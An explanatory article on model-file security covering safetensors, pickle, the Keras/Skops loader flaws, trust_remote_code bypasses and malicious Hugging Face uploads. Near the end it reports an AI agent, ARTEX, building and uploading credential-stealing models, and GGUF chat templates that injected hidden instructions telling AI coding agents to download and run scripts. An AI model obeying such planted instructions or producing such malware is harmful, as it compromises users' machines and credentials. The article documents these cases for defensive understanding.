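Therefore, no tensor can refer to memory outside the file. The positions start at the beginning of the data, never decrease from one tensor to the next, and finish at the end of the file, so they all lie within the data. Every byte of data also belongs to exactly one tensor, so tensors can't overlap.

This check always finishes, because the limit on the header's size also limits how many tensors it can list, and each tensor needs only a few multiplications and comparisons. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the file isn't a program whose behaviour the checker has to predict. The checker doesn't look at the weights, which can include infinity or "not a number".

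Suppose the only forbidden action is running code chosen by the file's author. If the loader has no bugs, no safetensors file is harmful, and a scanner that passes every well-formed file is both sound and complete. The file contains no names of callables, so the packages on the user's machine don't matter unless one of them interferes with the loader.

### What auditors found in the loader

The AI organisations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had Trail of Bits look for bugs in the safetensors loader. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that the review took two person-weeks and found ten problems, none of high severity. The core library is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and the auditors found no code in it that switched this protection off.

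One problem was that the library didn't compare the tensors' positions with the length of the file, so someone could append data to make a file that was also valid in another format. Two programs could then read the same file as different models. The current check on the last tensor prevents this. The auditors also found that a very large shape could make the size calculation overflow, and the current code checks each multiplication for this.

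The JSON standard also doesn't specify what a program should do if a header uses the same name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, but other software might accept it and choose either entry. A scanner and a loader could therefore read different weights from one file, but this wouldn't make either of them run the file author's code. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a fully specified binary header. Hugging Face kept JSON and warns in its documentation that some parsers may not enforce the ban on duplicate names.

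A one-week review by two people can't prove that a loader has no bugs. But a proof is more realistic for safetensors than for most formats because its library is small. Hugging Face puts it at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format for numerical data.

### Who wants to replace pickle

The audit allowed the three organisations to move toward making safetensors their default, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Hugging Face reports in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) that safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on its platform. The company argues that the risk of running malicious code was acceptable while machine learning was young, but not once open sharing of models became central to the field.

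In April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that also hosts PyTorch. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face call this a step towards "using a safe serialization format everywhere by default". PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes the format as a replacement for "the unsafe pickle format".

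PyTorch's save function still produces pickles. Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors for saving models, but the announcement of this work gives no date. So far, PyTorch has changed only its default for loading, when version 2.6 turned on weights-only restrictions.

### Why researchers keep using it

The engineer Nelson Elhage used to think that pickle had almost no valid uses, but became more sympathetic after taking a job in machine learning. *What's with ML software and pickles?*, a post on Elhage's blog Made of Bugs, explains that researchers write code to answer questions and soon throw most of it away. They care most about trying many ideas quickly.

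Suppose a researcher invents a new kind of layer. She has to send the model to a computing cluster, save snapshots in case a machine fails, and reload the trained model for experiments. With pickle she can save the whole model object, including the new layer, without any preparation. A data-only format would also require a description of the model and code to rebuild it, and she might have to change both for her next idea. Old pickles often stop working when the code changes, but most belong to failed experiments that nobody will look at again. The security risk is also low while the same few people write and load all the files.

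Elhage sees a bigger problem when the habit spreads to files that strangers will load. Most published PyTorch weights need only simple lists and dictionaries, so they gain little from pickle's flexibility. Safetensors would suit these files, but it stores only a flat collection of named tensors, and researchers often want nested structures or settings in the same file. Google's machine-learning frameworks have largely avoided pickle, but Elhage suspects that PyTorch became dominant because researchers find it easier to learn and modify.

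This is a good argument for allowing pickle inside a research group, but a much weaker one for publishing pickles, since a group can use them for its experiments and convert only the final weights.

### How common pickle still is

At ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted files by model format in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In the last count, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model, and those repositories had more than 2.1 billion monthly downloads.

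About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may have loaded the safer file instead of a pickle. But repositories with only pickles accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month, and they included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Downloads of both kinds of repository were rising.

PyTorch's weights-only unpickler can protect many people who still depend on pickle. But it couldn't load at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories in Kellas and colleagues' sample, and those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the survey's final month.

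Since then, GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, has become more common. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by late November, 226,310 of the site's 3.27 million repositories were GGUF.

### When JSON describes code

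Replacing pickle with a text format doesn't make a loader safe if the text can still specify which functions the loader calls. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio and colleagues examined two loaders that can restore a whole model and that their developers presented as secure. These were Keras with its "safe mode" on and Skops, a library for saving models made with scikit-learn, a toolkit for simpler kinds of machine learning.

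Keras and skops both use JSON to describe the model's structure, and their loaders turn names in the JSON into Python objects. Keras's safe mode blocks the compiled Python code that a Lambda layer can carry. Skops lists any unfamiliar types in the file and asks the user to approve them.

The researchers read the source code of both loaders and found six previously unknown flaws. Each let a model file run an attacker's code while loading:

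| Loader | Assumption that failed | How developers fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Names in the file refer only to parts of a model | Accept names only from trusted modules |
| Keras | Everything in Keras's own modules is harmless | Accept only objects designed for saving, and block several internal functions |
| Keras | Safe mode applies to every format the loader accepts | Extend safe mode to an older format |
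| Skops | The approved type limits what else the file can reach | Show the user each attribute the file accesses |
| Skops | The loader uses the name that it checked | Require the two to match |
| Skops | Every file goes through the Skops loader | Stop falling back to a pickle loader without permission |

Pickle loaders have failed in the same ways. The third and sixth flaws resemble the PyTorch flaw that let TorchScript files bypass the weights-only unpickler.

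The second flaw is a real case of permitted functions combining into an attack. Keras had just restricted files to a short list of modules, mostly its own. Digregorio and colleagues found that a file could use functions in those modules to turn off safe mode, then load more content without that protection. An auditor who checked each function separately, with safe mode on, could have missed this.

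After the third flaw was reported, Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. The team doubted that a truly safe mode was possible in Python, because "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code". Keras's developers still fixed the flaw.

Google's remark applies to formats in which the file specifies Python functions, but not to all models. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can save a model as JSON without any executable code. All its models have the same basic structure, so the library already contains the code and the file supplies only the details. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much a format can express, not just on whether it is JSON or pickle. This supports moving to safetensors, which can express very little.

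They also found that reassuring labels affect people's judgement. They asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be loading one with Keras. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the share worried about code execution fell from 83% to 15%. The sample was small, but the shift was large, and safe mode didn't deserve that much confidence.

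Scanners can add to the problem when a format is new. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded test files for the flaws. The site labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format. A label of "not checked" would have been accurate.

### Weights-only and whole-model formats

Safetensors avoids these flaws by leaving out the model's structure. Digregorio and colleagues call a format self-contained if its files hold everything needed to restore a model. With a weights-only format, the user has to get the model's code from somewhere else. The table compares the main options:

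| Format | What the file holds | Main risk while loading | What else the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Tensors and text labels | A bug in the loader | The model's code |
| PyTorch weights, restricted loader | Tensors and simple Python objects | A bug in the loader or a dangerous permitted callable | The model's code |
| GGUF | Tensors, settings and often a chat template | A bug in the loader | The program that runs the model, and the template |
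| ONNX | Weights and a graph of standard operations | A bug in the loader | The program that runs the operations, and any extensions |
| Keras or Skops | Weights and a description that names Python objects | A name that reaches a dangerous function | Any custom types the user approves |
| Unrestricted pickle | Almost any Python object | The file can run its author's code by design | The file's author |

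ONNX is a useful compromise between the two kinds of format. Its files describe a whole model, but only as a combination of predefined operations such as multiplying tensors. Scikit-learn's documentation calls it the "most secure solution" for saving models. But ONNX can't represent many scikit-learn models, and the documentation recommends it only for making predictions, not for further training.

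Shifting the trust problem from the weights to the code can help, though Digregorio and colleagues object that this is all weights-only formats do. One piece of code can serve thousands of weights files, so experts can review it once and users can keep the reviewed version. Elhage observes that with pickle, a careful review of a model's code isn't enough, because the program may later download a weights file that runs different code. Safetensors removes this second source of code.

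### Code shipped beside the weights

For common designs, the model's code is already in an installed library such as Hugging Face's Transformers, so the download needs only weights and a configuration file that specifies the design. Developers of new designs often add their own Python files to the repository. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option.

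In July 2026, the security company Zafran published several ways around this safeguard in Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library. They worked regardless of the format of the weights. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one case, the library fetched the repository's configuration twice, and an attacker could change it between the two fetches, a gap that Zafran measured at about 0.3 seconds. In other cases, the loader found code in places the check didn't cover.

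Hugging Face had already fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0, released in May, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. The check now applies to the same code that is loaded, which is also the advantage a restricted loader has over a scanner. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team acknowledged.

Transformers had another problem with the order of its steps. One feature saved a repository's Python file on the user's computer before asking for permission, according to *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. The library didn't run the file without consent, but the file stayed on the computer even if the user refused. The file could do harm later if loading a trusted model picked it up from the same storage area. As of 1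 September, CERT/CC knew of no fix.

Attackers don't need a flaw if they can persuade people to run a script. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI repository included a Python file that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, though that count doesn't measure how many people ran the file.

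JFrog found a more unusual case on 24 November. It concludes in *The Agent That Robbed Itself* that an AI agent called ARTEX built, uploaded and tested malicious models (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). The first was a fake language model that hid the same credential-stealing code in Python files and in two pickles. When the agent tested the model, the code stole the agent's own passwords and keys and posted them on Hugging Face.

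Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model with no weights. It relied on Python files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. PyTorch's weights-only loading would have blocked the first model's pickles, but only refusing to run the repository's code would have stopped the Python files.

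A library could refuse to run any code from repositories. Hugging Face's datasets library has partly done this. It used to run Python scripts that came with the data, but the company gradually restricted this, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. If model libraries did the same, each new design would have to wait until somebody added its code to a library or published it as a package. Users would still have to trust that code, but they could choose a fixed version that others had reviewed.

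### Instructions in chat templates

Two days after JFrog's report, a scan of every public model on Hugging Face found attacks that needed neither pickle nor Python files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text a language model reads. The templates added hidden instructions to the conversation. They couldn't start programs by themselves, because software that runs GGUF models usually limits what a template can do.

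In three of the models, a common phrase in the user's message triggered an instruction for AI coding agents to download and run a script. This could harm users whose agent had permission to run commands. The other two model files ended with an attached Windows program that gave an outsider remote control of the computer. Their template made the model begin each answer by asking the user to run a command that would start the program. The attacker added this instruction only on 26 November, so earlier downloads contained the program but not the instruction that led users to start it.

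GGUF software ignores data after the last tensor, so the hidden program didn't affect loading. Düzgün points out that the safetensors loader would have refused such a file, because it requires tensors to fill the file exactly. The library lacked this check when Trail of Bits audited it in 2023. But safetensors wouldn't have stopped the half of the attack that used the chat template, because repositories that use safetensors keep chat templates in a separate file.

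Loading one of these models runs none of the attacker's programs, so a scanner that guarantees only safe loading could correctly pass it. The harm comes later, when a person or an agent follows the instructions. To prevent that harm, a scanner would have to determine what the added text might lead someone to do, which is much harder than checking the positions of tensors. A site could still detect many changes by comparing each template with the one from the original model's developer, but rejecting every difference would also block harmless improvements.

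Few people seem to check these templates by hand. According to the abstract of a November conference talk hosted by OWASP (2026), a security organisation, "almost no one inspects" them. Some software also runs templates without the usual restrictions. ThreatRoundup notes that the template in the first model JFrog found could have run code directly on servers running such software.

### What to do with existing pickles

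Even if everyone published new weights as safetensors, millions of people would still have old pickles. Many authors have converted their models, but Kellas and colleagues found that these authors often leave the pickle in the repository for older software, and loading it can still be dangerous.

Conversion is also risky because the pickle has to be read first. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the tool for converting PyTorch models could run malicious code. A hosting site can reduce this risk by converting each file once, on an isolated machine or with a restricted loader, so that users never have to open the original. The new file still needs checking for altered weights, because malicious code run during conversion could have changed them. Models that depend on custom Python objects also need new code to rebuild those objects.

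For pickles that nobody can convert, Elhage suggests a list of approved files, each identified by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Python would refuse to unpickle any file not on the list. An attacker couldn't get a new file past this check by using an unlisted gadget, because even a small change to an approved file would change its hash. Someone would still have to decide whether each file was harmless before listing it, and check again after any package update that changed the functions the file calls.
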